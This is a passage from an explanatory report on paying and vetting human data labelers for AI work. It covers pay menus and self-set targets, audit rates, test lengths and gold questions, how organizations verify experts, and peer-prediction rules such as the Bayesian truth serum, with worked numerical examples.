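The flat plan in the first menu has a similar weakness, since it pays 50 cents to anyone who clicks at random. For each labeler with 50% accuracy, the requester pays 10 cents more per task than if the only plan were 80 cents per correct answer. Replacing the flat plan with one that pays 78.8 cents for a right answer and 2 cents for a wrong one cuts this extra cost to 0.4 cents and still separates labelers at 62.5%. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proves that menus which separate people by their private beliefs always cost more than a single contract, but that the extra cost can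 be as small as one likes. In practice there is a limit, because the labeler's reason to choose carefully shrinks along with the cost, and few people will work out which plan is better to gain 0.4 cents.

### Wagers on one's own answers

A requester can also give labelers some money and let them bet on themselves. Suppose each receives $10 and may stake any part of it, at even odds, on scoring at least 14 out of 20. The requester should not let them bet on failing, because they could then guarantee a win by answering badly.

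The size of the stake is a poor measure of confidence. A labeler who cares only about average winnings should stake the full $10 whenever their chance of success is above 50%, whether it is 51% or 99%. Cautious labelers stake less, by an amount that depends on how cautious they are. If two labelers are both 70% sure of passing, one whose utility is the square root of their total money should stake about $6.90, while one whose utility is the logarithm should stake $4. A requester who compared their stakes would wrongly conclude that the first was more confident.

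Asking people to choose between a bet on themselves and a lottery with known odds avoids that confusion but introduces another, because some people like having the outcome depend on their own performance. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* gives the example of someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of finishing in the top half on a task but still prefers betting on it to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. A requester who saw only this choice would conclude that the person was at least 70% sure. The researchers isolate this desire for control by comparing the choices people make under different conditions.

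The same desire could lead labelers to choose payment by results even when flat pay would earn them more. This should be less of a problem with self-set targets, because pay depends on the labeler's own score whichever target they choose.

### When precision costs money

Some work depends on how much effort a labeler is willing to make. For example, a requester might want to know what share of a model's legal answers contain a serious error. A labeler can estimate this by checking a sample of the answers. The precision of the estimate, defined as 1 divided by its variance, doubles when the labeler checks twice as many answers. The requester doesn't know how burdensome each labeler finds this work or how many answers they actually checked.

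Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates*, solve both problems with an auction followed by a scoring rule:

1. The requester announces the precision it needs, and each labeler reports what it would cost them to provide it.
2. The labeler with the lowest reported cost gets the job, but the requester scales the payment using the second-lowest cost.
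3. The labeler makes the estimate and reports both the estimate and its precision.
4. Once the true value is known, a strictly proper scoring rule determines the payment.

Labelers can't gain by misreporting their costs. Someone who wins by understating their cost is paid based on a cost below their own, and expects to lose money however much work they do. Overstating a cost doesn't raise the labeler's payment and may lose them a profitable job. The scoring rule then makes it best for the winner to report the estimate and its precision truthfully.

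Suppose the lowest cost of providing the required precision is $120 and the second-lowest is $150, with costs proportional to precision. Under the logarithmic rule, the winner profits most by providing 25% more precision than requested, spending $150 and receiving about $183 on average. Under the quadratic rule, the winner would provide 56% more and receive $225. In simulations with two to 20 bidders, Papakonstantinou and colleagues also found the logarithmic rule cheapest and the quadratic rule most expensive. But the logarithmic rule's penalties have no limit, so they recommend a related family of rules that costs nearly as little and caps the penalties.

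Two conditions make this auction hard to use with labelers. First, the ranking of labelers by cost must be the same at every level of precision. A generalist may be cheaper for a rough estimate and a specialist for an exact one, and the researchers prove that honest reporting fails when cost curves cross in this way. Second, the winner must be able to lose money on a bad estimate, so platforms that can't fine workers can't run the auction as designed. Raising every payment until none is negative wouldn't solve this, because it would give people a reason to understate their costs and win jobs they shouldn't have.

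Zou (2026), in *Brave New Data*, finds that some buyers shouldn't make pay depend on experts' claims at all. In this model, an expert has a private opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a coding problem is fit for an AI benchmark. The expert reports this opinion and then searches for proof of one answer or the other. The buyer would like to offer more for proof of an answer that the expert thinks unlikely, since only surprising proof changes the decision. But experts will report honestly only if those who think an answer likelier are offered at least as large a reward for proving it. Because these requirements conflict, the best contract offers every expert the same reward for proof and nothing for failing to find any.

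The buyer still uses the opinion, because a failed search means something different when the expert expected to succeed. The expert has no financial reason to lie or to tell the truth about it, so a small benefit from sounding certain would be enough to distort the report, as with hourly pay.

### Overconfidence and caution

Menus of pay plans reveal what labelers believe about their own accuracy, but Sakurai and colleagues acknowledge that workers are sometimes over- or underconfident. Broad accuracy ranges help with small mistakes, but not with mistakes that put a labeler in the wrong range. A labeler who is 60% accurate but believes the figure is 80% will choose the plan that pays 80 cents per right answer and average 48 cents a task, instead of 52.5 cents on the middle plan. The requester saves money but mistakenly puts the labeler in the top group.

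Labelers are slow to learn from experience that they chose the wrong plan, because over 20 tasks the mistake costs them 90 cents on average, while luck alone typically moves their total by about $1.75. Letting them try some practice questions and see their score before they choose would help more. The requester can also measure the accuracy of everyone who picked a given plan and use that figure to estimate the accuracy of new members. If people on the top plan turn out to be right 68% of the time, the requester should treat a new member of that group as about 68% accurate, even though the plan was meant for people above 75%.

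Dislike of risk pushes people toward flat pay. Suppose a labeler can choose between a flat 50 cents per task and 80 cents per right answer. A labeler who is indifferent to risk will prefer the second plan if they expect to get more than 62.5% of tasks right. For a labeler who values each payment at its square root, that threshold rises to 79% when the choice covers a single task. If the choice covers 20 tasks and the labeler considers the total pay, the threshold is only about 63%, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. A requester should therefore have labelers choose a plan for a whole batch.

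Caution has fairly little effect on the targets people set for themselves when they know roughly how they will do. In the 20-question example with a $20 base payment, the labeler with 70% accuracy would still name 14 even if the value they placed on money grew only as its square root. Caution matters more when people are less certain. Suppose a labeler expects to score 18 if the test is on biology and 6 if it is on physics, and thinks the two equally likely. Not counting the base payment, a target of 6 pays $12 or $24, and a target of 18 pays nothing or $36. Both average $18, but a cautious person will choose 6. The requester would then mistake a good biologist for someone who knows little about anything, and could have avoided this by telling the labeler the subject beforehand.

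Uncertain pay can also deter the workers a requester most wants. Horita and Matsubara (2014) point out in *Managing Crowd-workers by Contingent Rewards* that payment by results helps keep insincere workers away, but sincere workers may see it as delayed payment and stay away too.

### When today's target sets tomorrow's pay

Soviet managers had a second reason to hide what they could do. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a factory that did well got a harder task. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman says that the reform reduced the problem without removing it. The coefficients were supposed to stay fixed for a five-year plan, which delayed the consequences of good performance, but the authorities had a history of adjusting such schemes along the way. His formulas leave out future periods, and he calls the multi-period problem "very messy". Snowberger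 (1977) then began to study it with a two-period model in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*.

For labelers the effect can go either way. A high target may lead to better-paid work, which is a reason to exaggerate, or to a stricter standard for keeping a bonus, which is a reason to be modest. If a labeler expects each extra question in the target to bring b dollars later, the best target becomes the

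(β + b − α)/(γ − α)

quantile of their expected score. With coefficients of $1, $2 and $3, a future gain of 50 cents per question raises the target of a labeler with 70% accuracy from 14 to 15, and a future loss of 50 cents lowers it to 13. If the gain is more than $1, everyone promises 20, and if the loss is more than $1, everyone promises zero.

Future pay can easily exceed these limits. If each extra question in the target adds $1 an hour to a labeler's rate for the next 100 hours of work, b is $100. To keep people from promising 20, the requester would have to set γ more than $100 above β. Menus have the same weakness. If a requester stops sending work to everyone who chose the flat plan, labelers will soon find out, and nobody will choose that plan again, however unsure they are.

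A labeler's expectations about the future can affect their work as well as their target. Suppose a labeler believes that each right answer today will cost them $1.50 later, because the requester will expect more of them. They will still give right answers up to the target, since each promised one earns $2, but they will stop there, because each one beyond it earns only $1. The requester then sees scores that match the predictions almost perfectly, and could easily mistake this for excellent self-knowledge.

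A requester can weaken the ratchet by fixing the terms in advance for a long period and by basing later pay rates on measured accuracy instead of targets. It can also ask for fewer targets. Weitzman argues that if nobody had to plan around the results, an economy could pay for output and would not need targets. A requester that can wait for the scores before assigning work does not have to plan around them, so it may do better to pay for right answers without asking for a prediction.

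## Checking claimed qualifications with audits, tests and hidden questions

A requester can check whether someone holds a medical licence by looking them up in a register, so it doesn't need a special pay scheme to get an honest answer. It can also verify degrees and years in a job, though this takes some time or money. There is no similar record of skill, so the requester has to measure it by testing labelers or checking their work.

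### How often a requester has to audit

Suppose a false claim gains a labeler g dollars if nobody checks it and costs them L dollars if the requester catches it. If the requester audits a share a of claims, and an audit always exposes a lie, a liar expects to gain

(1 − a)g − aL.

Telling the truth gains nothing, so lying doesn't pay as long as

a ≥ g/(g + L).

Suppose a successful lie gains someone g = $400, and a lie that is caught brings a penalty of L. To deter lying, the requester has to audit 80% of claims if L is $100, but only 20% if L is $1,600. If an audit exposes only a share s of lies, the required rate is g/[s(g + L)]. For example, if forged diplomas fool the auditor 30% of the time, s is 0.7. The 20% rate then rises to 29%, and the 80% rate rises to 114%, so even auditing every claim would not deter lying.

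Mercor can reverse a labeler's pay for the affected work, remove them from projects or suspend them from the platform. Reversing the pay only cancels the gain, so L is whatever else the labeler loses, mainly the hours they worked for nothing and future work. If a banned labeler can return under another name, they keep the future work, and L shrinks to the price and trouble of a new account. If L is $150, the price one account trader demanded, deterring a lie that gains $400 requires auditing 73% of claims. An impostor may also have less to lose than a real expert, who could have kept earning expert rates honestly.

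Identity checks can therefore deter people from lying about their degrees, even though the checks don't verify degrees. Under Mercor's *ID Verification* rules, labelers submit a government ID and a short selfie video, and they usually do so again each time they accept an offer. This makes it harder for a banned person to come back, which raises L.

For the best-paid work, g is too large for occasional audits to deter false claims. *Introducing Domain Experts*, by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research and AI projects, recommends paying language specialists at least $30 an hour and healthcare professionals at least $100. At those rates, a language specialist who passes as a doctor for 40 hours gains $2,800. With a 20% chance of an audit, the requester would need to set L to at least four times g, or $11,200, to deter this, so it is simpler to look up every doctor's licence.

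Random audits are better suited to work that continues over time, because the chance of being caught grows with each submission. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test of medical AI, 141 physicians wrote 2,500 cases, or about 18 each, and senior clinicians randomly audited roughly 20% of those that passed an earlier screening. At that rate, if someone faked 18 cases and all of them passed the screening, there would be a 98% chance that at least one was audited.

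### Checking only the claims that matter

Economists call this kind of problem costly verification. A requester can save money by checking only claims that would change its decision. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 20 had a rare qualification and 49 falsely claimed it. The requester has no reason to check the other 931, who don't claim the qualification. At $30 a check, verifying the 69 claims costs $2,070, compared with $30,000 for checking everyone.

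A requester can save even more when it has only one place to fill. Suppose it already has a labeler whose work is worth $600 to it, several newcomers know what their own work would be worth, and a check costs $100. If no newcomer claims more than $700, the requester keeps its current labeler, because hiring a newcomer wouldn't repay the cost of the check. Otherwise it checks only the highest claim, hires that person if the claim is true, and keeps its current labeler if it is false. A newcomer whose work is worth $500 gains nothing by claiming $900, and the requester never pays for more than one check.

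The requester must carry out the checks it announces. When the threat of being checked deters lying, the checks find no liars, and a manager may be tempted to stop them as a waste of money. If the checks stop, labelers will have an incentive to lie again as soon as they notice.

### How long a test has to be

A test of skill is less conclusive than a register because luck affects the score. Suppose a requester wants labelers who are right 90% of the time and wants to turn away those who are right 80% of the time. It will let 5% of the weaker group pass by luck, and it wants 80% of the stronger group to pass. The number of questions it needs is about

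n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 83.

The square roots measure how much each group's scores vary by chance, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. Because the formula squares the gap between the groups, small differences take many questions to detect. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 280 questions, while telling 90% from coin-flipping takes only eight.

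| Questions | Pass mark | Coin-flippers who pass | Labelers with 80% accuracy who pass | Labelers with 90% accuracy who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 50% | 81% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.02% | 21% | 68% |
| 83 | 73 | Almost none | 4% | 79% |

A short entry quiz can screen out people who know nothing, but it can't confirm a claim of 90% accuracy. If one applicant in five is 90% accurate and the rest are 80% accurate, 55% of those who pass the 20-question test will come from the weaker group. With 83 questions, that share falls to 17%. Allowing retakes undoes much of the benefit of testing. An 80% accurate labeler who gets three attempts at the 20-question test, with new questions each time, has a 50% chance of passing at least once.

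For quick tasks, the requester can mix the test questions into paid work. A labeler who answers 1,000 questions a week, one in ten of them gold, will answer 83 gold questions in less than a week. Expert work is much slower. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare finished pieces of work to see how well AI models do professional tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so 83 of them would take over two working weeks and, at $100 an hour, cost more than $8,300 per candidate.

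### Checking labelers who may legitimately disagree

The test calculation assumes that each question has a right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* deals with comparisons on which careful people can differ. In its model, a labeler judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. When careful, they choose answer A with probability p, the share of the population that prefers it. Overall,

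P(labeler chooses A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2.

The usual way to estimate η is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons. If the expert chooses A with probability e, the two agree with probability

½ + 2η(p − ½)(e − ½).

Suppose p and e are both 0.75. A labeler who is always careful agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the comparisons agrees 60% of the time. Telling them apart with the same error rates as before would take about 2,400 checks. If p and e are both 0.95, the agreement rates are 90.5% and 82.4%, and about 116 checks are enough.

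The researchers calculated how well an ideal test could do on four real datasets. On three of them, where most comparisons were close, the test would need 100 to 500 checks to reduce errors to a reasonable level. A company whose labelers each produce 1,000 labels a week would have to check a few hundred per person. If it paid the experts to do the labeling instead, it would need a way to assess them.

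Their alternative is to show the same labeler some comparisons twice. People who flip coins match their own earlier answers half the time, while careful people nearly always do. If a careful labeler contradicts themselves on a share δ/2 of the repeats, the overall rate of agreement is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

When δ is 0.1, a labeler who is always careful is consistent 95% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of comparisons is consistent 86% of the time. The requester can tell them apart with about 70 repeated comparisons, without paying an expert.

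The formula assumes that careful people contradict themselves no more often on close comparisons than on clear ones, which seems doubtful. A careless labeler can also look perfectly consistent by always choosing the longer answer. More importantly for a requester checking expertise, repeated questions measure care and can't replace a test of knowledge, because a labeler who is wrong about a drug dose will probably be wrong both times.

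### Paying for the results of checks

*How Humans Help LLMs* also compares the usual fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark with a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the share of checks the labeler passes. The benchmark is what the company would gain if it could observe each labeler's care directly.

With n checks, the company's shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus contract and 1/n under a linear one. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its former size under the bonus contract and to 25% under the linear one. The researchers prove that no contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than the linear one does as checks increase.

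The bonus does worse than linear pay because labelers respond to the pass mark. As checks become more accurate, a labeler can take less care and still be fairly likely to pass, so labelers aim closer to the mark and some miss it through bad luck. Those who are risk-averse want higher pay to make up for the risk of missing it. Under linear pay, good and bad luck average out over many checks.

These results describe how fast each contract improves, so they don't settle which is better with only 20 checks. They also depend on how much the labeler dislikes risk. If labelers care only about average earnings and payments have no limits, linear pay can reach the ideal with a single check. A requester with many checks should prefer linear pay, but the case for it is weaker when experts do only a few long tasks.

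### Choosing gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives two criteria for gold questions in preference data. The questions should have nearly certain answers, because a careful labeler is as likely as a careless one to get a 50/50 question wrong. They should also look like the ordinary questions, so that labelers treat both alike. The researchers suggest using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because labelers can learn to recognize a small set.

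One way to find hidden test questions is to have a reward model predict which answer people will prefer, then select the comparisons on which it is most certain. Human experts can then review the selection. Among the most certain tenth of comparisons, the model's prediction matched the recorded human choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets tested. This method takes little effort and finds questions that catch careless people. But most of the questions will be easy, so passing them is poor evidence of specialist knowledge.

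The researchers tested the second criterion with 90 people on Prolific. Each person made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two AI answers, and two of the nine were gold questions. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like ordinary ones. The other half saw the same two questions with an added line that identified them as attention checks and gave the response to choose. Participants who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

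| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven: both gold right | Accuracy on the other seven: at least one gold wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate from inaccurate labelers somewhat better, as the researchers expected. But the difference between the two gaps was only 4.1 points, and with 45 people in each half and seven questions per person, chance would typically move it by about 5. One instructed question told people to choose an answer that explained how to humiliate an ex-partner online, although the task was to choose the safer response. A careful person who followed the main instruction would have failed the check. The experiment therefore offers only weak support for the second criterion. It also had no group without gold questions,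 so it can't show whether those questions made anyone work harder.

### How organizations vet experts

Organizations that hire experts for AI work now often combine documents with tests. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation and a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management. Candidates then had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Those chosen averaged 14 years of experience, yet experts comparing the same work agreed only 71% of the time. Disagreement with one other expert is therefore weak evidence that someone is unqualified. The agreement rate also doesn't show that the vetting failed, because the experts were judging style and format too.

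Prolific checks doctors against official registers, such as that of the UK's General Medical Council. Fewer than one applicant in seven reaches that stage, according to Prolific's *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare*. In some fields, applicants must also take a short skills test, and Prolific admits only the top scorers, according to its *Domain Experts*. It is less clear whether Mercor verifies degrees. Its identity-check instructions describe a separate background check of employment and education history, but its detailed account of that check lists criminal records, professional discipline, lawsuits and watchlists, and describes no procedure for confirming a degree.

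Trial work shows more directly whether someone can do the job. Applicants to *Xpertbench* (2026), a project that tests AI on expert tasks, had to pass through an exam in their field and then a trial task with the same instructions as the real work. A senior colleague reviewed the result and could reject it or send it back for revision. A trial task can reveal that a licensed doctor is bad at writing test questions, which checking a professional register can't.

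*PhysicianBench* (2026) largely avoided the problem of verifying strangers by recruiting 11 clinicians through professional networks at Stanford. The clinicians also had an easier job, which was to check that the test questions reflected answers specialists had already given to the underlying cases. A company with 30,000 contractors can't rely on personal networks alone to keep out impostors.

All these accounts come from the organizations themselves. They describe what requesters check, but not how many false claims got through or how many real experts failed, so we can't tell from them how well the checks work.

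Requesters on open platforms often improvise their standards for choosing workers. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people who had commissioned data work for AI, 46 of them through MTurk. One considered an approval rating above 95% good, while others required 98% or 99%. The minimum number of past tasks they required ranged from 50 to 1,000. A worker with 100 past tasks and three unfair rejections would meet some of these standards and fail others, regardless of skill.

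### How checks fail

Leaked questions can make a long test as misleading as a short one. A labeler with 80% accuracy who has seen half the answers in advance will score

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%

on average, exactly like the people the requester wants. Adding questions doesn't help if half of the new ones leak too. Under iMerit's *Profile Validity Policy*, the data-labeling company removes anyone who shares test content or has another person take the test, and its software may record the applicant's screen, webcam and microphone. Replacing the questions regularly would also make leaked answers less useful.

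A chatbot can provide similar help without a leak. In *GDPval*, professionals rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, as good as or better than a human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, and models have improved since. A trial task that applicants do at home may therefore measure a model's ability instead of their own. Mercor prohibits undisclosed AI use and takes several screenshots an hour while labelers work, but a screenshot can't show a chatbot on a phone. A live conversation in which applicants have to explain their answers would be harder to fake.

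Checks can also fail because the person who passes the ID check and the test then shares the account and lets someone else do the work, as the trade in Outlier accounts showed. Mercor allows one account per person and, since July 2026, has blocked sign-ins through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A helper in the same country could still get through. Asking for another selfie at random moments during the work would check more directly who is doing it.

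Each extra check also risks turning away skilled people. Even the 83-question test rejects about a fifth of labelers with 90% accuracy. Some requesters whom Rothschild and colleagues interviewed used time spent as a sign of effort, and one rejected work that took far less time than the requester's own team had needed in trials. Someone who draws boxes around objects in images all day will be much faster than a requester who has drawn a few for practice, so this rule can reject the most experienced workers.

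Workers also had to keep proving skills they had already demonstrated, often without pay. Mercor says applicants take each of its AI-run interviews, which usually last about 20 minutes, only once, and the result counts for any other application that requires it. This reduces the burden on applicants, but it also means that a lucky or dishonest result carries over to other applications.

Unpaid tests are most likely to deter people who can earn more elsewhere. A doctor who can earn $100 an hour gives up $200 to take a two-hour test, while someone who can earn $15 an hour gives up $30. Paying for the test would remove this disadvantage but would attract people who only want the fee. A requester can limit that by checking licences first, which is cheap, and offering the paid test only to people with genuine licences.

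## Paying for honest judgments when no answer key exists

Requesters have no gold questions for many comparisons, because expert answers cost too much or because nobody knows the right answer. They may still have a second labeler's judgment of the same item. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a labeler's reports against other labelers' reports instead of an answer key. Some of these rules also pay skilled labelers more without asking anyone how skilled they are.

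### Two faults in paying for agreement

Under the simplest rule, output agreement, a labeler earns $1 whenever their answer matches a partner's. Suppose two labelers answer yes/no questions for which "yes" is right half the time. When they work carefully, each has 80% accuracy and they err independently. They match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so each earns 68 cents a question on average. If they both say "yes" to everything without reading it, they always match and each earns $1 a question.

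Output agreement also pays people to hide a correct minority view. A pharmacologist may see that a dose is too high but expect 70% of labelers to miss the error. If a match pays $1, the pharmacologist can expect to earn 30 cents by reporting the error and 70 cents by keeping quiet.

The temptation can arise even when most labelers have no particular misconception. In an example from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, products are equally likely to be good or poor, and 85% of raters like a good one while 45% like a poor one. The same numbers could describe labelers who approve or disapprove of a model's answers. A labeler who disapproves should conclude that the answer is 79% likely to be poor. But poor answers also win approval fairly often, so the chance that a partner approves is

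0.79 × 45% + 0.21 × 85% ≈ 54%.

The labeler earns more by switching to "approve", and the requester loses a useful warning.

Output agreement works when labelers always think their own answer is the one a partner is most likely to give. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) gives the example of people counting the customers in the same restaurant at the same time. That condition can fail when someone dislikes a popular product, because they can be sure of their own experience and still expect most people to disagree.

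### The original peer-prediction method

Miller and colleagues' method uses a labeler's report to predict what a partner will say, and pays for the quality of the prediction:

1. The labeler reports "approve" or "disapprove".
2. The requester calculates how likely a partner is to approve, given that report. In the example, this is 71% after "approve" and 54% after "disapprove".
3. When the partner's report arrives, the requester pays the labeler as if they had stated that probability themselves, using a proper scoring rule.

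Under the quadratic rule with a $1 maximum, the payments are:

| Labeler's report | Partner approves | Partner disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 92 cents | 49 cents |
| Disapprove | 78 cents | 71 cents |

A labeler who disapproves averages 75 cents by saying so and 72 cents by pretending to approve. One who approves averages 79 cents by saying so and 76 cents by pretending to disapprove. Labelers don't have to calculate these averages themselves if they trust the requester's arithmetic and expect their partners to be honest.

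Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their behavior. But approving everything is also an equilibrium if everyone does it, and it pays 92 cents per answer, compared with an average of 78 cents when everyone is honest. The rule thus protects the minority view but still rewards blind agreement.

The requester also must know that half of the answers are good and how often labelers approve of each kind. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating this from past ratings. Labelers must share these beliefs, or the calculation in step 2 will be wrong for them. Suppose a labeler has private reasons to think an answer is 90% likely to be good. After reading it and disapproving, they still expect a partner to approve 73% of the time. This is much closer to the 71% that the requester infers from "approve" than to the 54% it infers from "disapprove",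 so the labeler does better by lying. The requester could let labelers report such private information, but this makes the task longer and harder to explain.

### Subtracting the agreement that needs no work

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the fact that labelers usually answer many questions. Their rule for yes/no questions needs no estimates of how often labelers approve:

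1. Two labelers each answer several questions, including one that they share.
2. They get 1 point if they agree on the shared question.
3. The requester picks another question that only the first labeler answered and a different one that only the second answered. It subtracts 1 point if those two answers match.
4. The requester multiplies the result by a sum of money large enough to cover the effort of answering.

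Answers to unrelated questions match only through habit or chance, so step 3 removes the agreement labelers could reach without reading anything. With balanced questions, two labelers of 80% accuracy agree on 68% of shared questions and 50% of unrelated ones. If each point is worth $1, they earn 68 − 50 = 18 cents per question on average. Labelers earn nothing if they always say "yes" (100% agreement on both kinds of question) or flip coins (50% on both).

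For a labeler of accuracy a and a partner of accuracy b, the average pay on balanced questions is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) − ½ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)/2.

This rises with a whenever the partner does better than guessing.

| Labeler's accuracy | Partner 60% accurate | Partner 80% accurate | Partner 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 cents | 0 cents | 0 cents |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 70% | 4 | 12 | 16 |
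| 80% | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 90% | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Pay also depends on the partner, so a labeler with 90% accuracy and a weak partner earns less than one with 70% accuracy and a good partner. A requester who wants to compare labelers should pair each with many randomly chosen partners.

It will also need a lot of questions. The previous section's test needed 83 gold questions to distinguish a labeler with 90% accuracy from one with 80%. If the labelers' partners are 80% accurate, achieving the same error rates takes about 360 shared questions, even if the requester uses all the labelers' other answers to estimate the agreement it subtracts. These can be ordinary work questions, but the requester must pay two people to answer each one.

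The reward falls further when one answer is more common than the other. If "yes" is right for a share h of questions, average pay is 2(2a − 1)(2b − 1)h(1 − h). When 90% of a model's answers are safe, two labelers with 80% accuracy earn an average of only 6.5 cents for judging safety, so the requester would have to nearly triple the value of a point to match the incentive for evenly split questions.

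Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium if everyone can be right more often than a coin toss, nobody knows who their partners are, and labelers can't tell in advance which questions will have weaker partners. If the questions also look alike before anyone reads them, no other equilibrium pays more. However, labelers would earn the same if they all worked carefully and then reported the opposite of what they thought. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unnatural and risky, which seems right for strangers who can't talk to each other.

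A likelier problem is that everyone flips coins because everyone expects the others to. A few trusted labelers can disrupt this, since careful work earns more whenever the partner is one of them. But the incentive can be weak. If one partner in 20 is a trusted labeler with 90% accuracy, the rest flip coins, and a point is worth $1, a labeler who could reach 80% accuracy gains only 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 cents per question by trying. If the labeler values the effort of answering at 12 cents, each point must be worth $10, compared with 67 cents when all partners are honest and 80% accurate.

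Individual scores can also be negative. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 point to every payment, which preserves the incentives but gives coin-flippers $1 a question while careful labelers get $1.18.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works with a single question and doesn't require the requester to know anything about the labelers' beliefs. Each labeler gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. The first part of the score is

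information score = ln(actual share who gave the labeler's answer / geometric mean of the shares everyone predicted for it).

An answer earns a positive score when it is more common than the group predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions:

prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share).

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The total score is the information score plus a positive weight times the prediction score.

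Honesty pays because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do. In Miller and colleagues' example, labelers who disapprove expect 46% of the others to disapprove, while those who approve expect only 29%. A disapproving labeler therefore thinks the group as a whole is underestimating disapproval. In a large, honest group, the information scores are:

| The model's answer is | Share who approve | Score for "approve" | Score for "disapprove" |
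|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85% | 0.22 | −0.73 |
| Poor | 45% | −0.30 | 0.38 |

Someone who disapproves of the answer thinks it is 79% likely to be poor. Reporting that disapproval earns them 0.79 × 0.38 − 0.21 × 0.73 ≈ 0.15 on average, while pretending to approve loses them about 0.19. The honest report earns more even though they expect most people to approve.

The total score also reflects skill. If its two parts have equal weight and the answer really is poor, disapproving labelers score 0.82 more than approving ones. This difference is the logarithm of 79%/35%, where 79% is the probability that disapproving labelers gave to the answer being poor and 35% is the probability that approving labelers gave. The rule thus ranks labelers by how strongly they believed the truth, even though the requester never learns it.

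This result depends on everyone having the same beliefs before seeing the item and updating them in the same way. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the original guarantees also require the number of people answering each question to grow without limit, and that in a later version for small groups, blind agreement earns the highest possible pay. The serum therefore suits a question put to hundreds of people better than a comparison that only two labelers will see. With equal weights, the group's scores add up to zero, so a requester who can't fine anyone has to add a base payment.

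### Paying more for matching on rare answers

Under the Peer Truth Serum of Faltings and colleagues, each labeler gives only one answer. The requester publishes R(x), the share of past reports that gave each answer x. If a labeler and a partner both report x, the labeler earns 1/R(x) dollars, and otherwise nothing. A match pays $10 on an answer that makes up 10% of past reports and $1.11 on one that makes up 90%.

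A labeler who sees an unsafe answer may expect only a 30% chance that a partner will also call it unsafe. If 10% of past reports were "unsafe", an honest report pays an average of 0.3 × $10 = $3, while reporting "safe" pays an average of 0.7 × $1.11 = 78 cents.

The rule requires what Faltings and colleagues call self-predicting beliefs. When a labeler judges an answer unsafe, their estimate of how often others will say "unsafe" must rise by a larger proportion than their estimate for any other label. Labelers must also start with the same beliefs, which the published shares should closely match, and they must not collude. Unlike the original method, the rule doesn't require everyone to update their beliefs in the same way. Faltings and colleagues prove that it is the only rule of its kind under their conditions, apart from changes of scale.

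The published shares can become outdated. Suppose a new version of a model gives unsafe answers much more often, but the published share is still 10%. A labeler who sees a safe answer might expect a partner to call it unsafe 20% of the time, perhaps by mistake. Falsely saying "unsafe" is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, compared with 89 cents for the truth. Lying pays more until the published share reaches 20%. The requester should therefore start a new count when the model changes.

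The next table applies the five rules to Miller and colleagues' example. The units differ between rules, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Rule | Labeler disapproves and says so | Labeler disapproves but says "approve" | Average if everyone is honest | Everyone always says "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Original peer prediction | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
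| Multi-task rule | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Bayesian truth serum (information score) | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Peer Truth Serum | 1.33 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.54, falling to 1.00 |

Only output agreement rewards an individual for hiding disapproval. Blind approval pays more than honesty under the first two rules. It also pays more at first under the Peer Truth Serum, but as the published share of "approve" approaches 100%, the payment for matching on "approve" falls to $1 and honesty pays more again.

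### Scales and rankings

Labelers often have more than two choices, such as the four grades in *Llama 2*. Two labelers who say "better" and "slightly better" have nearly agreed, but a rule that counts only exact matches gives them nothing. Correlated agreement, one of several rules described in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), extends the multi-task rule to any number of answers. The requester finds which pairs of answers occur together more often on the same question than on different questions, then counts each of those pairs as a match and applies the same subtraction as before. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the requester knows these patterns or can estimate them accurately, which takes more data as the number of possible answers grows.

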